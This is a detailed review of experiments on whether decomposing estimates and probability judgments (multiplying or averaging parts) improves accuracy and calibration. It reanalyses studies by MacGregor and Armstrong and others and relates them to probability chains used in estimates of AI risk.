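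| Questions | Number | Direct | Decomposed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, extreme and uncertain | 6 | 99.3 | 3.0 | 33 |
| 1975, extreme and uncertain | 3 | 18.0 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| 1988, neither | 5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 1975, not extreme | 1 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Decomposition helped on all nine extreme and uncertain questions. According to the paper, it made no overall difference on the other six. The omitted 1975 question, about families, also fits the hypothesis. Its answer, 57 million, is large, but students knew it fairly well, and decomposition barely changed their accuracy.

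The error factor of 99.3 is for the group's pooled guesses, in which much of the scatter between individuals has cancelled out. An error that large means the group as a whole guessed far too high or far too low. This is a bias of about 2 in the log-error formula, and asking more people would not have removed it. Supplying a breakdown reduced it to about 0.5.

The reanalysis is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the table suggests, because the researchers chose the groups after the results were in. They set the boundary at seven digits partly because that split the questions about equally, and five of the 16 questions from 1988 fell into neither group. They also picked the uncertain questions by how much the estimates varied, which favours questions where direct guessing had gone badly. The cut-offs for spread are also hard to reuse, because MacGregor and Armstrong equate a base-10 logarithm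 of 1.3 with a ratio of two between the upper and lower quartiles, when it corresponds to a ratio of 20.

### The experiment of 1994

MacGregor and Armstrong therefore ran a new experiment. They recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper, assigned them at random to direct or decomposed questions, and collected 1,078 estimates. Of the ten questions, four had answers of at most four digits and six had answers of at least seven. People given the direct questions answered every one in their session, while those given the decomposed questions had time for only half.

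The error ratios are geometric means over individuals. The last column, which is not in the original paper, gives the ratio between the two errors.

| Question | True answer | Direct | Decomposed | Effect of decomposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 times better |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.1 times worse |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 9.6 times worse |
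| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 1.9 times worse |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | 20 times better |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | 1.4 times worse |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 times better |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50 times better |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 times better |
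| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.24 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 times better |

The direction of the results mostly fit the hypothesis. Decomposition helped on five of the six extreme questions and hurt on three of the other four. Of the five gains on extreme questions, only those for area, car accidents and wheat were statistically significant individually. Among the other four questions, the loss on immigrants was significant, but so was the gain on the coin. When MacGregor and Armstrong combined the questions in each group, they found a significant gain for the extreme ones (p < 0.001) and a significant loss for the others (p < 0.05). They acknowledge that these tests overstate the significance because the estimates were not completely independent.

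Their summary figures are much larger than the typical effect. They report "approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy" on extreme questions and a 458% increase in error on the others. Both numbers are medians of differences between error ratios. For the six extreme questions, the differences range from −3.20 to 91.47, with a median of 19.78. That median is a difference in points on the error-ratio scale and does not mean that errors became 20 times smaller. For the other four questions, the median difference is −4.58, which they express as 458%.

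Measured as ratios, the geometric mean gain from decomposition is about 4.7-fold on the extreme questions, and the loss is about 2-fold on the questions about smaller numbers. Most of that loss comes from the question about immigrants. Without it, decomposed estimates of the smaller numbers were only about 17% worse than direct ones. The same confusion appears in the reanalysis, which reports the change from 1.8 to 2.3 as a 50% higher error, although the increase is only 28%.

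Even an average gain of 4.7 on the extreme questions may be slightly too high. The largest gain was on the car accident question, for which the paper gives a decomposed error ratio of 1.86. That ratio is inconsistent with the quartiles in the same paper, so one of the published figures must be wrong. According to the quartiles, a quarter of the decomposed estimates were 1.2 million or less, at least 20 times too low, and another quarter were 63 million or more, at least 2.6 times too high. Even if all the other estimates had been exactly right, the geometric mean error ratio would have been about 2.7. Using 2.7 for this question lowers the average gain to 4.4.

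### Why the area question worked and the immigrant question failed

The middle half of the direct estimates of the area of the United States ran from 10,000 square miles, about the size of Massachusetts, to 2 million. The true figure is 3.5 million, so at least three-quarters of the people guessed too low, many of them by a wide margin. The middle half of the decomposed estimates ran from about 2.5 to 5.8 million, a range that is proportionally much narrower and includes the true figure.

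One would expect this result if people knew something about the country's size but could not express it in square miles. For example, someone who pictures a rectangle 2,700 miles wide and 1,300 miles high can multiply the two to get about 3.5 million square miles. People are familiar with distances in miles from driving and flying, but almost nobody needs to know a country's area. Decomposition removed the bias and most of the scatter because the width and height were easier to estimate than the area.

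On the immigrant question, the middle half of the direct estimates ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, with the true figure of 2,800 near the bottom. Decomposition moved that range to between 4,000 and 550,000, entirely above the true figure. MacGregor and Armstrong explain that answers for each part were as widely spread as answers for the target, and that the errors were not independent. Multiplying parts like these widens the spread, as error theory predicts.

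This was also the question on which the median answer for the US population was wrong by a factor of almost two. *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic, 1989), a follow-up on training people to write their own breakdowns, likewise found that wrong facts in a breakdown can seriously bias the answer. But a factor of two can't account for an error ratio of 47. The rest of the error may come from the parts after the population. To get from roughly 260 million people to 2,800 immigrants, those parts have to multiply to about 1 in 90,000. If they were mostly percentages, as they were in 1975, some would have to be tiny, so even an answer of 1% could be 100 times too high. People would then have had to estimate a very large number and some very small ones instead of a single manageable one.

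This makes the question a poor test of whether decomposition is bad for small quantities in general. The breakdown for bank failures had the same problem, because it also used the population, and the median answer for that was off by a factor of 1.42. These two questions account for nearly all the harm from decomposition among the four smaller numbers. Looking up the population could avoid some of that harm. Any forecaster would do this in practice, and Henrion and colleagues did it for their participants in a 1993 experiment.

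### Whether the parts were easier

For six of the questions, MacGregor and Armstrong checked whether the parts were easier to judge than the whole by comparing how much people's answers varied on each part and on the target. The parts were easier for the coin, the presidents and the bushels of wheat. Decomposition improved the estimates for the coin and the wheat, and made the estimate for the presidents slightly but not significantly worse. The parts were not easier for immigrants, bank failures or *TV Guide*, and decomposition made all three estimates worse.

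By this test, the ease of the parts predicts the result for five of the six questions. The number of digits predicts it for four, failing on *TV Guide* and the coin. So the evidence for requiring easier parts is at least as good as the evidence for requiring a large number, but six questions are too few to show which matters more. Only the wheat question met every condition, with an extreme, uncertain target and easier parts, and it had the largest gain.

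### Effects on confidence

People who broke the estimate into parts were less confident. Before answering, participants rated their knowledge of the topic and how accurate they expected to be, each from 1 to 10. Afterwards they gave the probability that their answer was within 10% of the truth. On all six questions for which MacGregor and Armstrong report these ratings, self-rated knowledge was lower in the decomposition group, for example 2.35 against 3.40 for *TV Guide*. The probabilities were lower on four of the six, with the largest difference on the question about presidents, 35.2% against 64.4%.

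Over all ten questions, people who gave direct estimates thought on average that 38.9% of their answers were within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% were. For people who used breakdowns, the figures were 32.6% and 9.0%. Overconfidence, the gap between expectation and result, was thus 28.0 percentage points for direct estimates and 23.6 for breakdowns. The improvement came entirely from lower confidence, since the share of answers within 10% of the truth fell slightly. Decomposition made very large errors rarer without making close answers more common. It may therefore help a good deal in judging whether a market is worth $10 million or $1 billion, but it probably won't help someone who needs a figure for a budget.

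MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that the extra work made people less confident. Breaking a question into parts makes people notice each thing they don't know, which is useful if they were too confident. But lower confidence did not reliably mean a worse answer. On the wheat question, people in the decomposition group rated their knowledge lower but made far smaller errors.

### Is the number of digits the right condition?

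The number of digits depends on the unit. MacGregor and Armstrong note that one could ask for the distance from New York to San Francisco in miles or in inches. It is about 2,600 miles, or 165 million inches, so the same distance is extreme in one unit and ordinary in the other. A bad choice of unit may well make people's guesses worse, but the simplest remedy is to choose a better unit. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* broadens the rule by recommending decomposition for large numbers and for quantities in an unfamiliar metric, which covers the area question rather well.

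The result also depends on where the boundary is set. After the reanalysis, MacGregor and Armstrong lowered their threshold from more than seven digits to seven or more, which made the area of the United States an extreme value. Under the old definition, the area question would have counted among the smaller numbers, where its 20-fold gain would have offset the losses and left an average gain of about 6%. The gain on the remaining extreme questions would have been 3.5-fold. There is a case for the change, since 3.5 million is not an everyday number. But the conclusion about small numbers is not firm, because it depends on how one question is classified. The experiment had no questions with five or six digits, so it can't show where the boundary should be.

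Large errors also leave more room for improvement. An error ratio can't go below 1, so direct estimates of the number of presidents, with a ratio of 1.23, could improve by a factor of 1.23 at most, while those of car accidents could improve by a factor of 93. Decomposition improved accuracy on all five questions with a direct error ratio above 15 and reduced it on four of the five with a ratio below 11. Sorting the questions by direct error ratio separates these two groups slightly better than sorting by number of digits, because the *TV Guide* question, where decomposition reduced accuracy, had an extreme answer that people guessed fairly well. The number of digits may matter mainly because it helps predict when direct guesses will be bad.

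Research on estimation partly supports the idea that numbers themselves are an obstacle. Kreis (2025), in *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation*, found that how well people estimate real quantities depends both on what they know about the subject and on how accurately they can place written numbers on a mental number line. In an example from Kreis, a quiz contestant guesses that Spain has 60 million people, when it has about 48 million, and that Ethiopia has 40 million, when it has nearly 129 million. Both populations are extreme by the 1994 definition, but the contestant does better on Spain because they know more about Europe.

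Another possible explanation for the 1994 results is that the breakdowns simply pushed people's answers upwards. The table shows the range of the middle half of the answers, converted from the logarithms in the paper.

| Question | True answer | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 3.71 | 1.6–3.0 | 2.6–4.3 |
| Presidents | 41 | 39–51 | 34–50 |
| Immigrants | 2,800 | 2,000–20,000 | 4,000–550,000 |
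| Bank failures | 4,004 | 120–5,000 | 1,500–83,000 |
| Area | 3.5 million | 0.01–2.0 million | 2.5–5.8 million |
| *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 1.5–35 million | 0.9–63 million |
| Athletic shoes | 23.4 million | 1–100 million | 56–690 million |
| Car accidents | 24.1 million | 0.1–1.5 million | 1.2–63 million |
| Men's trousers | 124 million | 1–100 million | 117–3,400 million |
| Wheat | 4.24 billion | 0.015–30 billion | 4.5–35 billion |

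Decomposition raised the middle of the range on nine of the ten questions. The change was tiny for *TV Guide* and small for the coin, but on the other seven it was a factor of between 7 and 63. For large numbers this usually helped, since direct guesses tended to be much too low. For athletic shoes the increase was too large, and at least three-quarters of the decomposed estimates were too high. For immigrants, where direct guesses already tended to be high, it made the estimates much worse. If these particular breakdowns tend to produce high answers, that would explain much of the difference between large and small numbers, even if avoiding extreme values has no special benefit. Both explanations could be partly right, and distinguishing them would require testing large quantities that people tend to overestimate.

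A test would also need very small quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to err in the opposite direction on these, guessing too high, but their only example, the 1-in-100-million chance of dying of botulism next year, is in a footnote. No question in the experiment had an answer below 1. Breaking such estimates into parts would make them worse if it pushes answers up, but better if it reduces bias of every kind. The unit also matters, because 1 in 100 million per person is the same as two or three deaths a year in a country of 260 million, which is neither very small nor hard to imagine.

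The 1975 and 1994 experiments also used only 15 questions between them, nearly all about the United States, and their participants were students or people who answered an advertisement in a university newspaper. MacGregor and Armstrong say they do not know how much their choice of questions affected the findings. They count three large quantities from a 1993 experiment by Hora and colleagues as further support.

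### A procedure for deciding when to decompose

MacGregor and Armstrong end with a procedure, which they base on "the limited evidence to date":

1. Ask people to rate how much they know about the target, or how accurate they expect to be. For an important problem, also collect direct estimates and measure their spread.
2. If uncertainty is above the midpoint of the scale, or the upper quartile is more than ten times the lower, ask about 20 people for a direct estimate. Consider decomposition if the geometric mean of the highest quarter of answers has seven or more digits.
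3. Have people estimate the parts as well, and compare the spread of the direct estimates with the spread for the parts and for the recombined answer. If the direct estimates vary less, use them. Otherwise, decompose.

The rating in the first step takes little effort and seems to work about as well as asking people for probabilities. Across six questions, ratings of knowledge, ratings of expected accuracy and the later probabilities all had correlations above 0.99 with each other. Any of the three can therefore be used to identify which questions people find hard, but the correlations don't show that any of them measures actual error.

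Applied to the experiment's own ten questions, the procedure selects decomposition for area, shoes, trousers and wheat. It selects direct estimates for the four smaller numbers and for *TV Guide*, where the highest quarter of guesses had a geometric mean of only six digits. It also selects direct estimates for car accidents, because they varied less than the decomposed ones. The geometric mean error ratio over all ten questions is then about 6.6. That is much better than the 11.6 from using direct estimates throughout, but no better than the 6.1 from decomposing every question. Decomposing only the six extreme questions gives 4.6. The procedure does worse than this mainly because it compares spreads. Most people who guessed the number of car accidents directly gave answers between 100,000 and 1.5 million, so they agreed fairly well, but nearly all of them were far too low.

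## Experiments on ranges of uncertainty and on self-made breakdowns

A single guess doesn't show whether the person making it realises how wrong it could be. Two experiments published in 1993 therefore asked people for a range of possible values and tested whether decomposition improved that range. The participants stated probabilities only about quantities that anyone can look up, such as a company's sales in a past year, and not about whether an event would happen.

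### Asking for a range

Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, describe the usual method, in which an analyst asks a person for several points of their probability distribution and fits a curve through them. The median is the value that the person thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The person gives the truth a 1% chance of being below the 1st percentile and a 1% chance of being above the 99th. A true value outside these limits is called a surprise, and a well-calibrated person should have one on 2% of questions.

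Most people have far more surprises, or true values outside their ranges, than they should. In an experiment by Alpert and Raiffa that Winkler and colleagues review, the surprise rate was 46%. Another group gave limits that should have produced surprises only 0.2% of the time, but had them 40% of the time. Experts also gave ranges that were too narrow. When ten space scientists gave 90% ranges for the reliability of space systems, 35 of the 80 ranges missed the true value, when about eight should have. If errors are unbiased and normally distributed, a surprise rate of 40% instead of 2% means the ranges are only about 36% as wide as they should be.

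Overconfidence tends to be worse on harder questions, so Winkler and colleagues suggest that decomposition may help by making the questions simpler. The analyst then needs a range for each part and a way to combine the ranges. The example below uses invented answers for the sales of a chain of shops, and assumes that the uncertainty about each part is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

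| Quantity | 1st percentile | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shops | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Sales per shop | $1.25 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| Total sales, if the parts are independent | $21 million | $100 million | $471 million |
| Total sales, if both parts are high or low together | $12.5 million | $100 million | $800 million |

Multiplying the two upper limits gives $800 million, which is the right upper limit only if the parts always rise and fall together. If they are independent, the chance of sales that high is about 1 in 1,000. For more complicated breakdowns, a computer can draw a random value for each part, multiply the values, and repeat this thousands of times.

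The same arithmetic shows how decomposition should affect overconfidence. Suppose people's ranges for three parts are all 36% as wide as they should be, which gives a surprise rate of 40%. If their errors are unbiased and independent, the range for the product will be too narrow by the same factor, and the surprise rate will stay at 40%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 but the analyst treats them as independent, the rate rises to 55%. Decomposition improves calibration only if people are less overconfident or less biased about the parts than about the whole.

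### An experiment that found no clear benefit

In *Divide and Conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) had people give a distribution for the target directly, make their own breakdown, or use one that the researchers supplied. Decomposition had no significant effect on the accuracy of the medians or on calibration.

The lack of improvement is striking because conditions were rather favourable. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the researchers told participants the US population, which people had misjudged in the 1994 experiment. Participants also said the parts were easier to estimate than the target. But parts can feel easier without being easy enough to offset the error that multiplying them adds.

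The number of surprises can stay the same even when the errors change direction. If direct estimates tend to be too low and decomposed ones too high, the surprises move from above the 99th percentile to below the 1st. The direction matters when, for example, a hospital uses the estimate to order vaccines, because it runs out if the estimate is too low and throws some away if it is too high.

The 1994 breakdowns mostly pushed answers upwards. In *Decomposition Can Harm the Accuracy of Behavioural Frequency Reports*, Belli, Schwarz and colleagues found a similar shift when they asked 87 people to recall how many telephone calls they had made at work, over either a week or six months. Breaking the question up by place or by time increased over-reporting in every comparison. This was segmentation, which adds the parts together, so multiplication can't be the only cause of the upward shift.

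One possible cause is that small parts leave more room for error above than below. If someone never called a place, any error in the number of calls they report must be too high. Someone who thinks of a share as "a few per cent" may answer 2% when the truth is 0.5%, which alone makes the product four times too high. If this is the explanation, breakdowns with several tiny percentages should overestimate the most. None of these experiments was designed to test that.

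### Why another experiment was more favourable

Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993), in *The Use of Decomposition in Probability Assessments of Continuous Variables*, had people assess three quantities, including the 1986 sales of Long's Drug Stores in Hawaii, each directly and through two different decompositions. Decomposition improved calibration, and MacGregor and Armstrong report that it was also more accurate for all three quantities. Testing two decompositions of each quantity was a good precaution, because success with only one might be due to a clever choice of parts.

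The size of the quantities may explain why the two experiments had different results. All three of Hora and colleagues' true values had at least eight digits, so their result fits the 1994 finding that decomposition helps with extreme values. But this explanation works only if Henrion and colleagues used smaller or better-known quantities, and MacGregor and Armstrong mention that experiment only for its methods.

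Giving participants the US population might explain part of the difference. It removes one source of error from a breakdown, which should favour decomposition. However, it also gives people who estimate directly a starting point for guessing how many cars or dentists the country has, which can improve their estimates and leave decomposition less to correct.

I find the small number of questions a more convincing explanation.

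The gains in the 1994 experiment varied so much that the average across three of its six extreme questions could range from 1.2-fold to more than 15-fold, depending on which three were chosen. Three quantities can show that decomposition sometimes works well, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often it does.

The results could also depend on how researchers ask for and score the ranges. Wider ranges reduce surprises without making the median more accurate, so an experiment can find better calibration and no gain in accuracy, or the reverse. In a 1978 experiment that Winkler and colleagues review, the surprise rate ran from 5% to 34% depending on which of five methods people used to state their uncertainty, though some of those methods may have helped by suggesting values to participants. With differences that large, two teams could easily get different calibration results for reasons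 unrelated to decomposition.

Practice with feedback is a better-tested remedy for overconfidence. It cut surprises from 34% to 19% in Alpert and Raiffa's experiment. In another experiment, two methods of practice cut them from 39% to 12% and from 50% to 6%. Even after practice, the rates were still well above 2%.

### Who makes the breakdown

In most of the favourable experiments, the researchers wrote the breakdowns, whereas forecasters usually have to write their own. In 1975, Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 people who broke down two problems themselves with 11 others who used supplied breakdowns. The self-made breakdowns led to less accurate estimates on both problems, but the differences were not statistically significant. With groups this small, the supplied breakdowns would have needed to cut errors by a factor of five or six for the difference to have a good chance of reaching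 significance, assuming individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 on the base-10 log scale.

The 1988 experiment in *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval* compared five levels of help. One group received none. Another listed relevant factors before estimating the target, and a third also estimated each item on its list. The other groups worked with parts chosen by the researchers. As the help became more structured, accuracy generally improved and people's answers varied less. This suggests that supplied breakdowns are better than self-made ones. However, the groups that made lists still judged the final total instead of calculating it from a formula, so some of their disadvantage may have come from combining the parts badly.

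*Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, by Lichtenstein and colleagues, tested whether training people to write breakdowns improves their judgments. Participants saw questions with wrong answers and judged whether each answer was too high or too low. They answered four questions unaided, took tutorials on writing breakdowns, then wrote one for each of four more questions. Most wrote proper formulas, but correct decisions rose only from 65% to 69%, when guessing would get 50%. The researchers called the gain unimpressive, and some of it could have come from practice, since the unaided questions came first.

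The task may understate the benefit, because a better estimate doesn't always change the decision. If the proposed answer is ten times too high, a person whose own estimate improves from five times too high to nearly perfect will call the proposed answer "too high" both times.

Training people to write formulas doesn't stop them from using the wrong facts that Lichtenstein and colleagues warned about. Suppose the true answer is 200,000 and the proposed answer is 600,000. Someone who uses a population figure four times too high in an otherwise perfect breakdown will calculate 800,000 and decide that 600,000 is too low. The calculation may also make the wrong answer look more trustworthy than a guess.

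Experts also make different breakdowns of the same problem. In a European exercise that Winkler and colleagues describe, eight teams estimated how likely a reactor's auxiliary feedwater system was to fail, using fault trees (diagrams of the combinations of faults that would disable a system). Unlike the other experiments here, this one was about the probability of an event.

| What the teams shared | Highest estimate divided by lowest |
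|---|---|
| Nothing, at the first evaluation | 25 |
| A comparison of their qualitative analyses, but not a fault tree | 36 |
| One fault tree, with different data | 9 |
| One fault tree and the same data | Nearly 1 |

On a logarithmic scale, adopting a common fault tree removed about two-fifths of the disagreement that remained after the teams had compared analyses. The rest came from the data. The true failure rate was unknown, so the common tree may have led the teams to agree on a wrong answer. The exercise does show that a single team's range is too narrow if it covers only uncertainty about the inputs to its own tree.

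### Combining a direct and a decomposed estimate

A forecaster who has made both kinds of estimate can combine them. *Problem Structuring Aids for Quantitative Estimation* (MacGregor and Lichtenstein, 1991) had people estimate a quantity by two methods and then reconcile the results. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, people tended to average, and their revised answers generally fell between the first two.

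Averaging two estimates helps most when they err in opposite directions, so that the errors cancel. The published quartiles from the 1994 experiment allow a rough test. In the table, each typical estimate is the midpoint between the lower and upper quartiles on a logarithmic scale, and the combined estimate is the geometric mean of the two.

| Question | True answer | Direct | Decomposed | Combined |
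|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 780 | 11,200 | 3,000 |
| Athletic shoes | 23.4 million | 10 million | 197 million | 44 million |
| Men's trousers | 124 million | 10 million | 631 million | 79 million |
| Wheat, bushels | 4.24 billion | 0.68 billion | 12.4 billion | 2.9 billion |

On these four questions, the combined estimate is more accurate than either the direct or the decomposed one. On the other six it falls between them, and for the area of the United States it is much worse than the decomposed estimate, which is almost perfect. Over all ten questions, the typical error is a factor of 5.2 for direct estimates, 2.9 for decomposed ones and 2.4 for combined ones.

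The kind of average matters when the estimates are far apart. An ordinary average of the two figures for athletic shoes is about 104 million, which is 4.4 times too high, while the geometric mean is 1.9 times too high. An ordinary average therefore does little to correct a breakdown that comes out too high.

Baron (1991), in *When does algorithmic decomposition help?*, argued that decomposition helps when a person's thinking is otherwise poor and may hinder when it is adequate. Forecasters often can't tell which case applies to them, and averaging the direct and decomposed estimates limits the damage from choosing the wrong one. But the 1994 figures combine the answers of different people, while one person's two estimates probably rest on many of the same beliefs. If the errors in both estimates have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale and a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces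 the standard deviation only to 0.57.

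## Experiments on the probabilities of events

Arguments about risk usually rest on judged probabilities, so experiments in which people judge probabilities are more relevant to them than experiments on film sales or car accidents. But these experiments test different kinds of decomposition. Conditioned assessment, which averages probabilities, has made estimates more accurate in some experiments. Most estimates of AI risk use probability chains, which multiply probabilities, and the evidence on those is more limited and more mixed.

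### Estimating the answers to a questionnaire

For the experiment in *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, Michael Burns and Judea Pearl obtained probabilities with known true values by asking 107 engineering undergraduates 24 yes-or-no questions about themselves. The questions formed 12 pairs, each linking a likely cause to its effect, such as whether a student's mother has blue eyes and whether the student does. Then 58 graduate students estimated what proportion of the undergraduates had answered in various ways, and the researchers paid them according to their accuracy.

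For each pair, a graduate student judged three proportions. These answers for the eye-colour pair are invented:

| Judgment | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Students whose mother has blue eyes | 30% |
| Of those, students who have blue eyes | 60% |
| Of the others, students who have blue eyes | 15% |

Conditioned assessment combines them into the share of all students with blue eyes:

P(student) = P(mother) × P(student given mother) + P(no mother) × P(student given no mother)
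= 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.15
= 0.18 + 0.105 = 0.285

("No mother" here is short for a mother without blue eyes.) Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, then gives the share of blue-eyed students whose mother also has blue eyes:

P(mother given student) = 0.18 / 0.285 = 0.63

Other graduate students estimated these last two proportions directly, so Burns and Pearl could compare the two methods. The computed answers were about as accurate as the direct ones, though each took three judgments instead of one. There were 48 comparisons, covering four conditional probabilities for each of the 12 pairs. Only nine showed a significant difference, and the computed answer was better in five of them.

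Most of these comparisons tested Bayes' theorem, where an error in one input can change the result more than it would change an average. If the 15% in the example should have been 25%, correcting it changes the share of students with blue eyes by 7 percentage points and the reversed probability by 12, from 63% to 51%. The experiment did not test a chain, because it did not score the probability that mother and student both have blue eyes.

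Burns and Pearl also describe earlier experiments by Gettys and colleagues on inferences with several stages. In the first, on questions about students' height, gender, test scores and majors, direct judgments were almost as accurate as answers computed with Bayes' theorem. This is surprising because the computed answers used the true frequencies rather than people's estimates. The computed answers were clearly better only in a second experiment, which used a version of the textbook problem about drawing from urns.

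### A gain from averaging

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which conditioned assessments were more accurate and more consistent than direct ones. In a conditioned assessment, to take an invented example, someone unsure whether Bolivia is larger than Egypt could first consider whether Bolivia is larger than France. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher put 32 general knowledge questions to graduate business students. They scored accuracy with a quadratic rule and measured consistency by having the students answer the questionnaire more than once.

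The researchers give two reasons. Averaging reduces random error, as the error model of Ravinder and colleagues predicts, and it makes people's answers less extreme, which helps when they are overconfident. If a person is right only 80% of the time when they say 95%, an answer closer to the middle will usually score better.

Neither benefit carries over to a probability chain. An average always lies between its parts, while a product of probabilities is lower than all of them (unless some are 0 or 1). Suppose the true values of two parts are 0.9 and 0.7:

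| | Average with equal weights | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Typical error if each part has an independent error of 10 points | 7 points | 11 points |
| Error if both parts are 10 points too low | 10 points, or 13% of the answer | 15 points, or 24% of the answer |

Multiplying moderate probabilities can also produce an extreme one. Five judgments of 50% average to 50%, but their product is about 3%. The 1996 result is therefore good evidence for averaging over circumstances but very little evidence for multiplying the probabilities of stages.

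### Compound forecasts of real events

The closest laboratory match to a probability chain is an experiment reported in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988). The researchers asked 36 students to forecast real events, such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar in the next two months. The students gave probabilities for single events, for one event assuming another had happened, and for compound events. The researchers then calculated the compound probabilities from the simpler ones.

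The probability that A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B given A), a two-step chain. Suppose a forecaster gives the pound a 20% chance of falling below a dollar, and says that interest rates would then have a 70% chance of rising. The calculated probability of both is 14%, which may differ from the forecaster's answer when asked about both directly. As in an estimate of AI risk, the steps are one-off events, the second judgment is conditional on the first, and the forecaster can't look up the answers. But these forecasts could be scored within months, which an estimate of AI risk can't be.

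The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at separating more likely events from less likely ones. Wright, Saunders and Ayton concluded that people may judge complex compound probabilities as well directly as by decomposing them. They also found very little difference between how well people judged compound events and simple ones, though they had expected people to do worse on compound events.

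The experiment doesn't show that multiplication makes forecasts worse. With 36 forecasters, it could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Some of its compound events required only that at least one of two events happen, so they weren't chains. The chains it did include were much shorter than those in most estimates of AI risk.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, discuss why the calculation might not have helped. It ensures that a person's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, but coherent probabilities can still be wrong. In the 1988 experiment, the students whose answers were more coherent were not significantly better calibrated, and a follow-up in 1994 found no relationship between coherence and calibration. Wright, Bolger and Rowe warn that combining biased simple probabilities will magnify the bias.

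By contrast, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, note recent findings that more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. They also developed a questionnaire to measure how well people understand and apply the rules of probability, which could help in choosing forecasters. But people who understand probability may also forecast better for other reasons, so mathematically adjusting someone else's answers to be coherent may not make them as accurate.

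Wright, Bolger and Rowe also suggest that the breakdown may not have matched how the students thought about the events. They recommend letting people decompose a problem in the way they prefer. In the experiments on quantities, however, breakdowns supplied by researchers generally did better than those people made themselves. For events too far in the future for anyone to check the forecasts, they say the only strategy left is to make sure the judgments are coherent. This supports using a chain but gives no reason to expect its answer to be accurate.

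### Direct judgments of "A and B" are usually too high

The best experimental argument for probability chains is that people estimate badly without them. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Bar-Hillel had people choose between gambles on a single event and gambles on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they overestimated the chance of every event in a series happening and underestimated the chance of at least one happening. In both cases their judgments were too close to the probabilities of the single events. For example, seven independent events that each have a 90% chance have only a 48% chance of all happening, but a person whose estimate stays too close to 90% will expect a higher figure.

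Much of the later research can't show how large this error is. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* notes that psychologists mostly ask which description is more probable and don't ask for a number. In the best-known question, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and many say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

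In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), students watched a computer draw marbles from several boxes and learned how often each box produced a particular kind of marble. They then gave a numerical estimate of the chance of getting two specified marbles, one from each of two boxes. In the first experiment, their answers were about 18 percentage points too high on average. More practice made their estimates for single boxes more accurate, but their estimates for two marbles were still 17 points too high.

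In the second experiment, some students could see their own estimates for the single boxes while they judged the combinations. This reduced the average overestimate from 20 points to 8. For half of these students, a weighted average of the two probabilities still predicted the answers better than their product did. The researchers' average gives 80% of the weight to the lower probability. If two boxes give a coloured marble 25% and 85% of the time, it predicts an answer of 37%, while the correct answer is 21%.

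The published averages also allow a rough check of what a calculator would have done for the students who couldn't see their earlier estimates. Multiplying the group's average estimates for single boxes gives answers within 7 points of the truth for each of the six possible pairs of coloured marbles, and about 2 points too high overall. The students' own answers to all the combination questions were about 20 points too high. (Averaging first hides some of the individual error, so one person's products would be less accurate than this.)

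Experience with real bets doesn't seem to remove the error. *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference* (Juslin, 2015) describes studies of people who had bet on football at least a couple of times a month for ten years or more. They were extremely accurate at turning odds into probabilities, and even allowed for the bookmaker's profit. Yet when the researchers added a likely result to a bet on an unlikely one, the bettors thought the combined bet was more likely to win than the original and would pay more for it.

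People make similar errors about world events. *The Probabilities of Unique Events* (Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird, 2012) asked 39 people about 16 pairs of possible events. On average, they gave a 39% chance to a terrorist attack with a nuclear weapon in the next decade, 27% to a substantial decrease in terrorism, and 26% to both. If the events were unrelated, the chance of both would be about 11%. It should be lower still, because a nuclear attack makes a decrease in terrorism less likely. In all eight pairs where the first event makes the second less likely, the average estimate of the chance of both was between 1.5 and 3.8 times the product of the average estimates for each event.

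No one knows the true probabilities of these events, so this shows only that the answers are inconsistent. The direct answer of 26% may be too high, or the 39% and 27% may be too low. Replacing the direct answer with the product of the other two would remove the inconsistency without showing which judgment was wrong.

### Products compared with the truth

Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, studied how people arrive at conditional probabilities, but their experiment also allows a more direct comparison between estimates made in parts and estimates made whole. They briefly showed students sets of 20 coloured shapes and asked, in separate trials, what share of the shapes were, say, red, what share of the red shapes were square, and what share of all the shapes were red squares. Multiplying the first two answers gives a two-step estimate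 of the third share.

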